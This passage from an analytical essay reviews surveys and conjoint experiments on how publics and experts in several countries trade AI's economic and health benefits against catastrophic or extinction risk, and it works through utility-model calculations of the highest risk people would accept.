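Brauner and colleagues measured perceived risk and benefit together. They surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, using 71 brief scenarios about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant saw a random 15 scenarios and rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how positive or negative it was overall. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

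In the preprint, Brauner and colleagues report that experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them. The inverse relation would predict this for people who like AI. The two groups agreed fairly closely about medical diagnosis and criminal use, but less about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so the average scenario had about 235 ratings from the public but only about 25 from experts, and the average expert rating for any one scenario is therefore uncertain.

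Brauner and colleagues also compared how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit in its overall judgment. This can be written as

value = a · benefit − b · risk

where a and b are weights estimated from the ratings. They found that experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups have a weight of 0.6 for benefit, while b is 0.4 for the public and 0.2 for experts. One extra point of risk would then cancel two-thirds of a point of benefit for the public, but only a third of a point for experts.

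Such a difference could indicate greater risk acceptance, because it lies in how people respond to the same risk rating rather than in how high a rating they give. It also suggests that the gap between experts and the public would not close completely even if both perceived the same risks. Similarly, Brauner and colleagues cite a nanotechnology study in which experts and laypeople viewed the risk differently because of differences in values as well as knowledge.

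But the weights only show how points on one rating scale trade off against points on another, and nobody knows what probability of harm a point represents. If an expert calls a 1% risk "high" and a layperson uses that word only for risks of 20% or more, the expert will seem less troubled by high risks even if both would refuse a 2% chance of catastrophe. A rating of overall value also doesn't show whether a person would go ahead.

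Some scenarios, such as "AI considers humans as a threat", describe only a bad outcome, with no benefit that might make it worth risking. People will rate such a scenario as risky and undesirable, but those ratings don't show what chance of it they would accept in return for cheaper goods or longer lives.

Neither Brauner and colleagues nor O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured acceptable risk, though the 1978 method would be easy to adapt. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in June 2023 for the chance that AI causes extinction, it could also have stated a benefit and asked how many times smaller that chance would have to be for the benefit to justify the risk. A person who answered 15% and "100 times" would accept a risk of up to 0.15%. A person who answered 1% and "ten times" would accept up to 0.1%, almost the same, despite thinking extinction is 15 times less likely.

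## Experiments in which citizens of several countries weigh innovation against safety

Researchers can use conjoint experiments to study how people weigh risks against benefits without asking them to name an acceptable risk. Participants choose between two options that differ in several features, and the researchers work out from thousands of choices how much each feature matters. Political scientists have used this method to compare how people in different countries want governments to control AI.

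### How a conjoint experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people weigh economic growth against extinction. She invents AI policies with three features and shows each respondent two policies at a time:

| Feature | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 4% a year | 2% a year |
| Chance of human extinction by 2050 | 2% | 1% |
| Who enforces the rules | The government | AI companies |

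A computer sets each feature at random, so a policy with 4% growth is no more likely than one with 2% growth to have the higher risk or a particular enforcer. If people choose the 4% policies more often, growth must be the reason.

If respondents choose policies with 4% growth 55% of the time and policies with 2% growth 45% of the time, the effect of the higher growth is 10 percentage points. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect, because it averages over all the combinations of other features. If respondents also choose policies with a 1% extinction risk 60% of the time and those with a 2% risk 40% of the time, the effect of the lower risk is 20 points.

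Growth and risk both have amounts, so the researcher can calculate a rate of exchange between them. Each percentage point of growth adds 5 points to a policy's chance of being chosen, and each percentage point of risk takes away 20:

rate of exchange = 5 / 20 = 0.25

On average, one more percentage point of growth makes up for a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk. Raising growth from 2% to 4% would therefore justify an extra half a percentage point of risk. The same rate may not apply to much larger gains, because extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The researcher would have to include 10% growth among the policies to learn what risk people would accept for the 10% growth that Jones considers.

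If a researcher had described the policies only as having "faster growth" or "lower risk", she could still find out which label attracted more people. But she could not divide one effect by the other to work out how much risk people would accept for a given amount of growth, because she would not know how much of either they had in mind. One person might take "lower risk" to mean a fall from 10% to 1%, and another a fall from 0.01% to zero.

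The average can also hide disagreement. If half of respondents always choose enforcement by government and the other half always choose enforcement by companies, the average effect of that feature is zero, although everyone cares about it.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from its online panels in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

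Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation, and were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its purpose was safety. Government authorship and international rules each added only about 3 points. Because all three features are labels rather than amounts, the sizes of these effects don't show how much innovation people would give up for a given amount of safety.

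The 12.5-point effect also understates how often people chose safety when they could. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so a respondent's choice couldn't depend on it. The last column below adjusts for those pairs.

| Country | Effect of a safety purpose, in percentage points | Approximate share choosing safety when the purposes differed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% |
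| Germany | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 51% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 61% |

In India and China, the effects are small enough that chance could explain them. Dynata's panels were short of less educated people, so it counted some Indian respondents' answers up to 17 times as heavily as the average, which makes the Indian estimate less certain. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries. The Chinese effect could be small because some people's strong preferences for safety cancel out others' strong preferences for innovation, rather than because people are indifferent.

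Careless answers could also shrink the measured effects. Lundgren and Tallberg included a demanding attention check, which 61% of respondents passed overall but only 47% in India. When they repeated the analysis using only respondents who passed, the preferences were slightly stronger but otherwise much the same.

People in the three rich countries prefer safety more strongly than people in the four middle-income ones. This fits Jones's argument that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on technology-driven growth. But GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research, notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI, so they may simply see less danger in it.

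A preference for safety also isn't a rejection of innovation. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), respondents gave safety proposals an average of about 4.7 and innovation proposals about 4.5, both above the midpoint of 4. Some people who want rapid innovation may even have chosen safety because they think companies will innovate anyway but will be careful only if regulated.

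### Whether optimists chose innovation

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". The answers allow a direct test of whether general optimism predicts how people choose between safety and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people on the opportunity side of the scale with people on the risk side, leaving out those at the midpoint.

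People who saw AI as a risk had a substantially stronger preference for safety, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before collecting the data. So did people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable and those who expected it to affect them badly. General optimism therefore gives some indication of how people choose between regulatory proposals.

Part of the difference between optimists and pessimists may reflect differences between countries. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and had the weakest preference for safety. They are therefore overrepresented among the optimists when the seven countries are pooled, and they may choose innovation more often for reasons unrelated to their optimism.

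Even within one country, optimists may choose innovation only because they see less danger. The two hypothetical Ipsos respondents, for example, disagreed about AI although both would accept a 20% risk.

A conjoint experiment could test this if it stated the danger, like the invented one with growth and extinction. If optimists still chose the riskier policies more often when everyone saw the same probabilities, that would be much better evidence that they accept more risk.

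Optimism is a weaker predictor of whether people want AI regulated at all. Across all respondents, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and agreeing that it requires regulation was only 0.11, so one attitude accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation is low partly because Chinese respondents were both the most optimistic and the most supportive of regulation. After adjusting for country and other characteristics, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. Support was generally high, with an average score of 5.3.

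Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. If a preference for innovation indicated a higher cutoff, this would contradict Jones's argument that richer people have less reason to gamble. But 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese respondents were classed as high-income, compared with about 13% of Germans, Britons and Americans, so the elite group probably includes many people from India and China, where the preference for safety is weakest.

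### New jobs against privacy and discrimination

An earlier experiment included economic benefits in the options people compared. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. Each respondent saw five pairs of algorithms and said which one in each pair the government should prohibit.

The algorithms varied in seven features. Two were economic: how likely people like the respondent were to lose their jobs, and whether the algorithm would create new jobs. The others were privacy, discrimination, how easily people could understand the algorithm, where it would operate, and whether it would make choices between humans and things. Ehret calls concerns such as privacy and discrimination "normative", meaning they are about right and wrong rather than economic gain.

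The table shows, in percentage points, how four features changed the chance that respondents chose to prohibit an algorithm. A negative number means the feature made them more willing to allow it.

| Country | High risk of unemployment | New jobs | Collects data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3 (not significant) | +9 |
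| China | +7 | −13 | +9 (weak evidence) | +4 (not significant) |
| India | +7 (for a "somewhat high" risk) | −7 (weak evidence) | +8 | +2 (not significant) |

New jobs would offset about three-fifths (13/22) of the objection to collecting data without consent in Germany, nearly all of it in India and all of it in Britain. They would more than offset the objection in China. The experiment found no clear objection in Chile.

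If the effects simply add up, creating new jobs and removing a high risk of unemployment would together make Germans 28 points less likely to prohibit an algorithm, while collecting data without consent and discriminating would together make them 39 points more likely to prohibit it. The totals are 25 and 24 in the United Kingdom, and 20 and 13 in China. Economic gain could therefore offset both faults in China and barely offset them in the United Kingdom, but not in Germany. These comparisons are rough because, on average, fewer than 200 people took part per country.

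Ehret also calculated how people would respond to an algorithm with every normative fault he considered. It would collect data without consent, discriminate, choose between humans and money, and be impossible to understand. Even if it created jobs with little risk of unemployment, Germans would be more likely than average to prohibit it, and Britons probably would be too. In Chile, India and China, the predicted response was not clearly different from average.

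He then reversed the combination, so that the algorithm had none of these faults but created a high risk of unemployment and no new jobs. Germans would be less likely than average to prohibit it, while the predictions for the other four countries were close to average. Britons would be less likely than average to prohibit an algorithm without these faults if it offered either new jobs or a low risk of unemployment, whereas Indians and Chinese people would be less likely to only if it offered both.

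Ehret concludes that the harm from ethically questionable systems "vastly outweighs" their economic benefits, but this is too strong as a general statement because he compares several serious faults together with only two economic benefits. In the United Kingdom and China, new jobs were enough to offset the privacy violation alone.

Respondents had to prohibit exactly one algorithm in each pair, so the average chance of prohibition was always 50%. A person who wanted to ban every algorithm could give the same answers as a person who wanted to ban none. Ehret therefore also asked people how much they approved of each algorithm, and found similar results.

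One part of the experiment resembles the choice in the economic models. The risk of unemployment fell on the respondent and people like her, while the new jobs benefited society. The new jobs had a larger effect than the unemployment risk in the United Kingdom, and nearly twice as large an effect in China. Many people in both countries seem willing to accept some risk to their own livelihoods for a wider benefit. But someone who loses her job can look for another, and Ehret did not say how many jobs the algorithm would create.

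### What people may mean by safety

Neither experiment included a growth rate or a probability of catastrophe. Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents that some people see workplace AI as a path to economic growth, but didn't quantify the growth or the risk. Both studies required people to choose, which most opinion polls don't, but neither can show how much extinction risk people would accept.

A respondent in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment could choose the safety proposals without thinking about extinction. Before comparing workplace proposals, respondents read that AI could replace many jobs. The policing introduction mentioned bias, excessive policing and violations of privacy, and the warfare introduction mentioned arms races, human responsibility and the laws of war.

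The safety purpose added 13.7 points in warfare, 12.1 in the workplace and 11.8 in policing. If fear of mass death explained the preference for safety, it should have been much stronger for missiles and attack drones than for accounting software. People seem to have chosen safety to prevent a wide range of harms, many of them not deadly.

Job losses alone can change how strictly people want governments to regulate AI. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries. Respondents were most likely to want strict rules for workplace AI when it destroyed jobs without making companies more profitable. Their demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created jobs. Because the scenarios were about employment, this demand is not evidence of a low tolerance for extinction risk, and its fall does not show that new jobs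 made people more willing to accept that risk.

Distrust of companies could also lead people to choose safety. GovAI reports that the public has low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves. A person who thinks a company will hide its mistakes may want strict safety rules even if she would accept a fairly high risk from a developer she trusted.

Lundgren and Tallberg's results partly support this explanation. People who trusted technology companies tended to see less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.37), and people who saw less risk had a weaker preference for safety. But distrust of companies as rule-makers can't explain much of that preference, which was almost the same whether governments or companies wrote the rules. The difference was only 1.3 points and could be due to chance. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred rules written by companies, yet they still favoured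 safety.

The Politico poll of September 2026 came closer to the economists' choice because it mentioned both the benefits and the risks of more powerful AI. Besides Americans, Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people each in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% of people in each country wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, while between 31% and 40% wanted to continue for significant benefits. In a separate question, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

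The poll also asked about falling behind other countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind in return for a safer and more responsible approach. But according to Irtafax, nearly half of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 thought the United States should not let other countries overtake it, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Those voters said they would accept risk for a benefit, which people do not say merely by calling AI an opportunity. But the question gave no probability, so a voter willing to risk a few serious accidents could give the same answer as one willing to accept a 10% chance of extinction.

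## Australia's 2025 survey: trading delay and longer lives against catastrophe

In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians whether they would delay advanced AI to make it safer, and whether they would accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for longer lives and an end to climate change. Unlike Politico's pollsters, the researchers stated the probabilities in their questions.

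The psychologist Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives the main results of this second wave of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, of which he is an author:

| What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|
| Delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| Delaying it by 50 years | A majority would support it |
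| Accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe to solve climate change and extend lives by 20 years | Half would refuse |
| How safe AI should be | 94% expect it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |

Of the survey answers described so far, those about longer lives come closest to measuring a cutoff. If half of people refuse a 1% risk, the median cutoff for those benefits is about 1%.

Noetel's article is an opinion piece arguing for stricter regulation, and it doesn't define catastrophe. He mentions biological weapons, nuclear strikes and "threats we haven't even considered", but gives no number of deaths. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) attributes the figures to a technical report compiled on 26 November 2025.

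### What the first wave left out

For the first wave, in January and February 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age and state. They used census data to adjust the results to reflect the Australian population. The money came from a fund linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI catastrophe a leading concern.

Australians were divided on AI in general. About four in ten supported its development and three in ten opposed it. Four in ten expected it to do more good than harm, and as many expected the opposite. They agreed much more on precaution, with nine in ten wanting a national regulator like the one that approves medicines. So at least three in ten must have both expected more good than harm and wanted a regulator, which is about three-quarters of the optimists.

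About a third of Australians thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and they ranked it the third most likely cause, after nuclear war and climate change. When asked to choose three priorities for their government, respondents most often picked preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. In an article about the first wave, the University of Queensland researchers wrote that people put this ahead of "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone".

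None of these answers required respondents to accept a loss of a stated size. A reader of the results worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. One of the researchers replied that they didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the tradeoffs clearer, for example by describing what respondents would lose under a cautious policy.

### The price of a ten-year wait

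Respondents in 2025 could support a safer AI only by accepting a later one. Let V be the value of a future in which AI arrives now and all goes well, and count a catastrophe as zero. If waiting ten years loses a share d of that value, the two options are worth:

going ahead now: 0.95 · V

waiting: 0.995 · (1 − d) · V

Waiting is better if 1 − d is greater than 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955. A person who supports the delay therefore thinks that by waiting she would lose less than about 4.5% of the value of a future with AI, or less than 0.46% for each year. If the 50-year delay reduces the risk by the same amount, its supporters think they would lose less than 0.1% a year.

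Whether these are small amounts depends on what a person expects from AI. A patient who hopes that AI will find a treatment for her cancer could die during a ten-year delay, while someone who expects only better chatbots would lose very little. Others might welcome a delay. In October 2025, Roy Morgan found that 61% of Australians thought AI created more problems than it solved for them personally.

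In Jones's take-it-or-leave-it model, the answer depends strongly on the benefit. The table adds the delay to his model, assuming that growth stays at 2% a year until AI arrives and that the risk of extinction applies on the day it arrives. The figures are scaled so that going ahead now with a 5% risk equals 100, and the planner prefers to wait if the figure for waiting is above 100.

| Curvature and benefit | Waiting 10 years | Waiting 50 years |
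|---|---|---|
| Log utility, 10% growth | 97.9 | 80.9 |
| γ = 2, 10% growth | 103.1 | 100.6 |
| γ = 2, 10% growth and lives twice as long | 98.7 | 84.9 |

The planner with γ = 2 would wait even 50 years for an AI that only brings wealth. She would accept at most a 4.9% risk of catastrophe for 10% growth, so she would rather never have the technology than take a 5% risk to get it now.

If AI also halves the death rate, she goes ahead at once. Over ten years, 9.5% of people die at the death rate Jones assumes, compared with 4.9% at half that rate. Waiting therefore adds 4.6 percentage points in ordinary deaths, about as much as the 4.5 points of extinction risk it removes. Because waiting also means losing growth, going ahead is the better choice.

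The 80% who support the delay thus behave like a planner with γ = 2 who expects AI to make people richer without making them live longer. This is only weak evidence against log utility, because a person with log utility would also support the delay if she expected AI to add little to growth.

As with a six-month pause, supporting the delay doesn't imply a low risk cutoff. A woman who would accept a 20% risk if the choice were now or never would still rather wait if she thinks the loss from waiting is less than 4.5%.

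Distrust also affects the answers. Noetel reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. A respondent who doubts that companies would use the ten years well will expect the risk to fall by less than the question states, so she has less reason to support the delay. If she supports it anyway, she must think that waiting would do very little harm.

### Twenty more years of life

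The question about longer lives offers a benefit in the same units as the danger, because both are years of life. A woman who expects to live another 40 years would live another 60 if the gamble succeeded. If she counts only her own expected years, she should accept any risk p for which

60 · (1 − p) > 40

which gives a cutoff of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The cutoff depends on how many years she has left:

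| Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 25% |

By this calculation, people should accept a 1% risk of catastrophe unless they already expect to live another 1,980 years. The calculation leaves out the benefit of solving climate change, so the true figures should be even higher.

Impatience lowers the cutoff because the extra years come at the end of life. If the woman with 40 years left discounts the future at 3% a year, her cutoff falls from 33% to 16%. She would refuse a 1% risk only if she discounted the future at more than 11% a year.

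Placing a very high value on life doesn't explain refusal either, because it increases the loss from dying and the benefit of each extra year in the same proportion.

The curvature of the utility function strongly affects how much risk faster growth justifies, but it barely affects how much risk longer lives justify. In Jones's model, raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 years while leaving growth at 2% justifies a risk of 9.5% with log utility, 8.6% with γ = 2 and 8.5% with γ = 3. Half of the Australians surveyed refused a risk about one-ninth as large. The lowest cutoff in Jones's table, 1.9% for 10% growth with γ = 3, is closer to their answers, but it applies to a purely financial benefit.

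So the half who refused must have had another reason. They may have doubted the offer. The woman with 40 years left should refuse if she thinks there is less than a 2% chance that AI will give her the extra 20. Probably few people are that sceptical about medical progress, though many may doubt that one technology could both lengthen lives and solve climate change. She may also doubt that the risk is only 1%, but to refuse for that reason alone, she would have to believe it was more than 33%.

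Concern for other people could be the explanation, but only if it takes a particular form. Other people alive today would face the same risk and gain the same 20 years, so counting them barely changes the highest risk worth accepting. Counting later generations needn't lower it much either. If AI would extend their lives from 80 years to 100, a risk of up to 20% would be worth taking for their sake.

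The cutoff falls much further if she thinks later generations would get those extra years anyway, through slower medical progress, because they would then bear the risk of extinction without gaining anything from it. Suppose each living person has 40 years left and gains 20, and everyone born later would live to 100 in either case. A respondent who gives all these people equal weight should refuse a 1% risk of extinction if she expects at least 20 future people for every person alive today.

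Others may refuse to gamble with human lives at any level of risk, even one in a million. Some may object specifically to companies or governments taking the gamble for people who haven't agreed to it. A researcher could identify these respondents by offering the same benefits at risks of 0.1% and 0.01% and seeing who still refused.

She could also vary who bears the danger. She could ask one group about a medicine that adds 20 years to a patient's life but has a 1% chance of killing the patient, and another group about an AI that adds 20 years to everyone's life but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If most people accepted the medicine but most refused the AI, the value they place on their own years could not explain the difference.

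### If catastrophe means less than extinction

All these calculations assume that a catastrophe kills everyone, but respondents may have pictured something smaller. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, so a 1% chance of a disaster that killed a million would give each person about a one-in-800,000 chance of dying, a very small risk to accept for 20 more years of life.

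Respondents who refuse a 1% chance of a million deaths would presumably also refuse a 1% chance of extinction, so the half of the sample who refuse the gamble have a cutoff for extinction below 1%, whichever disaster they had in mind. The half who accept it may have been thinking of a million deaths and might refuse if they knew that everyone could die. The median cutoff for extinction is therefore probably no higher than 1% for these benefits, and it could be much lower.

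Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimate of catastrophic risk, which he puts at 2%, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. The results support this for the half who refused a 1% risk. The other half might accept 2%, or even 10%, for the same benefits.

### As safe as flying

Almost all Australians (94%) expect AI to meet a safety standard at least as high as commercial aviation's. Noetel compares this standard with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Based on AI experts' own estimates, he puts it at 30,000 times riskier.

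For aviation, he gives a 1-in-30-million chance of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year, which are consistent if people board planes 4.5 billion times a year. For AI, he gives a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. He doesn't show how he combined these numbers, but we can work backwards.

Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which fits his comparison of AI's danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day with about 330 people on each. Over the 75 years to 2100, that adds up to 45 million deaths, or 0.55% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the average catastrophe would have to kill about 27% of humanity to produce that many expected deaths.

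The larger multiple gives a similar answer. Multiplying 30,000 by 150 gives 4.5 million deaths a year, or 4.1% of humanity by 2100. If the AI experts' estimate is 12%, the top of Noetel's range, the average catastrophe would kill about 34% of humanity. A mixture of outcomes could plausibly produce these averages. For instance, if one catastrophe in five killed everyone and the others killed a tenth of humanity, the average would be 28%.

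So Noetel probably multiplied the chance of catastrophe by the number of people it might kill and spread the deaths evenly over the century. If so, he compared deaths per year with deaths per year, and his units match. The risk per flight plays no part in the multiple. A reader who tries to use it will get a very different number, depending on how much flying and how much AI she compares:

| Comparison, using the same 600,000 deaths a year from AI | AI's risk as a multiple of flying's |
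|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide in a year | 4,000 |
| A person's risk from one year of AI and from one flight | 2,200 |
| A person's risk from one year of AI and from ten flights | 220 |
| A person's risk from AI until 2100 and from one flight | 165,000 |

*The promise of AI’s power and application of Aviation’s 10⁻⁹ safety risk*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, gives the aviation industry's benchmark as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For a single AI system running day and night, that rate would allow a 0.07% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The forecasters' 2% is about 30 times as high.

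If the forecasts are right, AI is between 30 and 165,000 times riskier than flying, depending on the measure, so the figure of 4,000 means little without its units. That figure also presents a small chance of an enormous disaster as a steady yearly toll. On the forecasters' lowest estimate, there is a 98% chance that no catastrophe happens by 2100, whereas planes crash somewhere in most years.

The aviation answer conflicts with the answer about longer lives if both are read as cutoffs for acceptable risk. At 150 deaths a year, flying would kill 11,250 people by 2100, about one in 730,000 of the world's population. Taken literally as a limit on extinction risk, the aviation standard would rule out any chance higher than that. A 1% risk is more than 7,000 times as high, yet only half of the sample refused it. At least 44% of respondents must have expected AI to be as safe as flying without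 refusing the 1% gamble.

These people aren't necessarily confused. A respondent can demand aviation-level safety without giving anything up when the researcher doesn't mention a trade-off, and she may be thinking of AI that drives cars or diagnoses illnesses. In the 1% question, she would get something valuable in return for the danger. The aviation result is therefore better evidence of how safe people think developers should try to make AI than of the most risk people would accept.

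### Answers about very small chances

After the first wave, one of the researchers remarked that most people, the researcher included, are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. Every risk in the two tradeoff questions falls in that range. A respondent may hear "1%" as "it could happen", and so would give the same answer to a risk ten times smaller. In everyday conversation, "a 1% chance" often means that something won't happen.

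Describing the probability differently could help, but no description is neutral. A survey could also describe a 1% risk of extinction as one chance in 100, a 99% chance that everybody survives, or 82 million expected deaths. People who read about 82 million deaths would probably be the least willing to accept the risk.

Respondents did consider the length of the delay to some extent. Support fell from 80% for ten years to a smaller majority for 50, as it should if waiting has drawbacks. But a respondent who has just supported a ten-year delay may support a longer one to be consistent, or may compare the two numbers instead of judging each separately. Asking a separate, randomly chosen group about each length would avoid this.

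Order could matter even more for the gamble on longer lives. Noetel writes that half wouldn't accept "even a 1 per cent" risk, which suggests that 1% was the lowest of several risks offered. A 1% risk would seem small to respondents who had first considered 20%, but it might seem large to those who began with it, since most people would be comparing it with no risk.

The answers a poll offers can change its result just as much. In Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), a report for an Australian campaign for AI safety, 36% of Australians chose strict rules for AI when a "balanced" approach was among the options, and 69% did when it was not. Removing the middle option thus moved about a third of the public to the strict side.

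Several of the Queensland results come from questions with no middle option. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. When asked whether the government should prioritise managing risks or driving innovation, 72% chose managing risks. Some of those people probably lean only slightly towards caution. This matters less for a cutoff, because a person must ultimately accept or refuse a gamble.

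The answers are also hypothetical. Nobody in the sample lost a treatment by supporting the delay or put anyone in danger by accepting the 1%. Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life, by contrast, from people's actual choices about danger. No experiment can offer people a real chance of extinction, so researchers can only check whether answers are stable. They could ask the same people again after a month, or after an hour of reading arguments on both sides.

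### A web vote on utopia or extinction

Visitors to an informal website face the same kind of choice. In its scenario, experts have worked out how to build a superintelligence but will build it only if most people vote yes. If they build it, there is a 90% chance that all diseases will be cured, everyone will live as long as they want and everyone will be wealthier than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance that everyone will be killed.

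The scenario is in some ways clearer than Noetel's summary of the Australian question. The bad outcome is explicitly human extinction, and the two probabilities add up to 100%, so no milder result is possible. The experts in the scenario are sure of the odds, which discourages a visitor from substituting her own.

The benefit is so large that her answer depends mostly on whether she values wealth or life. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a 7.1% risk for infinite consumption and a 30.4% risk if people also lived twice as long. She would therefore vote yes only if the utopia brought longer lives as well as wealth.

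We would still learn little about the public from a count of the votes. People who find such a site and vote are likely to be unusually interested in AI. The page also quotes well-known researchers and executives who put the real danger at between 10% and 25%, which may make a 10% risk seem either normal or alarming. Voters respond to only one level of risk, so a no could come from someone who would accept 9% or from someone who would accept no risk at all.

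### How optimists answered

Noetel doesn't report whether people who were optimistic about AI answered the tradeoff questions differently from people who were not. Other surveys of Australians allow only rough limits. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, 30% of Australians said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, according to Information Age's *Aussies more scared than excited about AI* (2025). If that sample is comparable to the Queensland one, the shares of optimists who gave each answer must lie within these ranges:

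| Answer in the 2025 survey | Share of everyone | Possible share of optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the 1% risk | About 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Support the ten-year delay | 80% | 33% to 100% |
| Expect AI to be at least as safe as aviation | 94% | 80% to 100% |

At least a third of optimists must have supported the delay, and at least four-fifths must have wanted aviation-level safety. On the one question that resembles a cutoff, the totals are consistent with anywhere from none to all of the optimists accepting the gamble.

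If half of Australians did not refuse the 1% risk and only 30% think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, at least 20% neither refused the risk nor called AI beneficial on balance. Some of them may have been undecided about one question or the other. But some probably dislike AI as it is and would still take a small risk of catastrophe for a longer life and a stable climate, so a pollster who counted only optimists as tolerant of risk would have missed them.

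The Safe AI campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. That share is close to the half who refused the 1% gamble, but the two groups could in principle have no members in common, because 46% and 50% add up to less than 100%.

Belief that AI might cause extinction doesn't explain all the refusals either. Only a quarter of Australians told Roy Morgan in 2025 that AI presented such a risk within 20 years. If the two samples are comparable, at least another quarter refused a 1% chance of catastrophe without holding that belief. They could do so because the researchers supplied the probability.

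The median cutoff of about 1% may not apply elsewhere. Australians are among the most wary of AI in the world. Melbourne Business School reports that 62% are worried and 45% optimistic, and that only 49% accept AI's use in society, one of the lowest shares of any country in the Melbourne–KPMG study. Australia is also rich, and its people live long and have good public health care, so 20 more years may add less there than in a country where many people die young. A person with 20 years left to live has a higher cutoff for the same gain than a person with 40.

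Asking the same questions in other countries would show whether countries with more optimists also have higher cutoffs. This wouldn't require much work. The first wave took three people about two weeks full-time, according to one of the researchers, who said repeating it abroad would mainly require census data for the adjustments. India would be harder to survey, because an online questionnaire misses people who can't read and researchers would have no good way to estimate their answers.

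## Experts asked how much AI risk they expect and how much they would tolerate

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security professionals to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and to give the highest probability that society should accept. The Australian researchers had instead told people how large the risk was and asked whether they would take it.

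### Two numbers from the same person

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that 111 people based in the United States completed between 30 April and 15 July. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to those who finished. Of the 111, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, including retired generals and former under secretaries.

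Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of respondents put the chance at 5% or higher, including 26% who put it at 10% or higher.

For the other question, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase it, respondents gave the highest risk of catastrophe they thought society should bear to gain "the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership". The second and third rows below are calculated from the published figures.

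| Highest risk society should accept | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% | 15% |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% |
| 20% or higher | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

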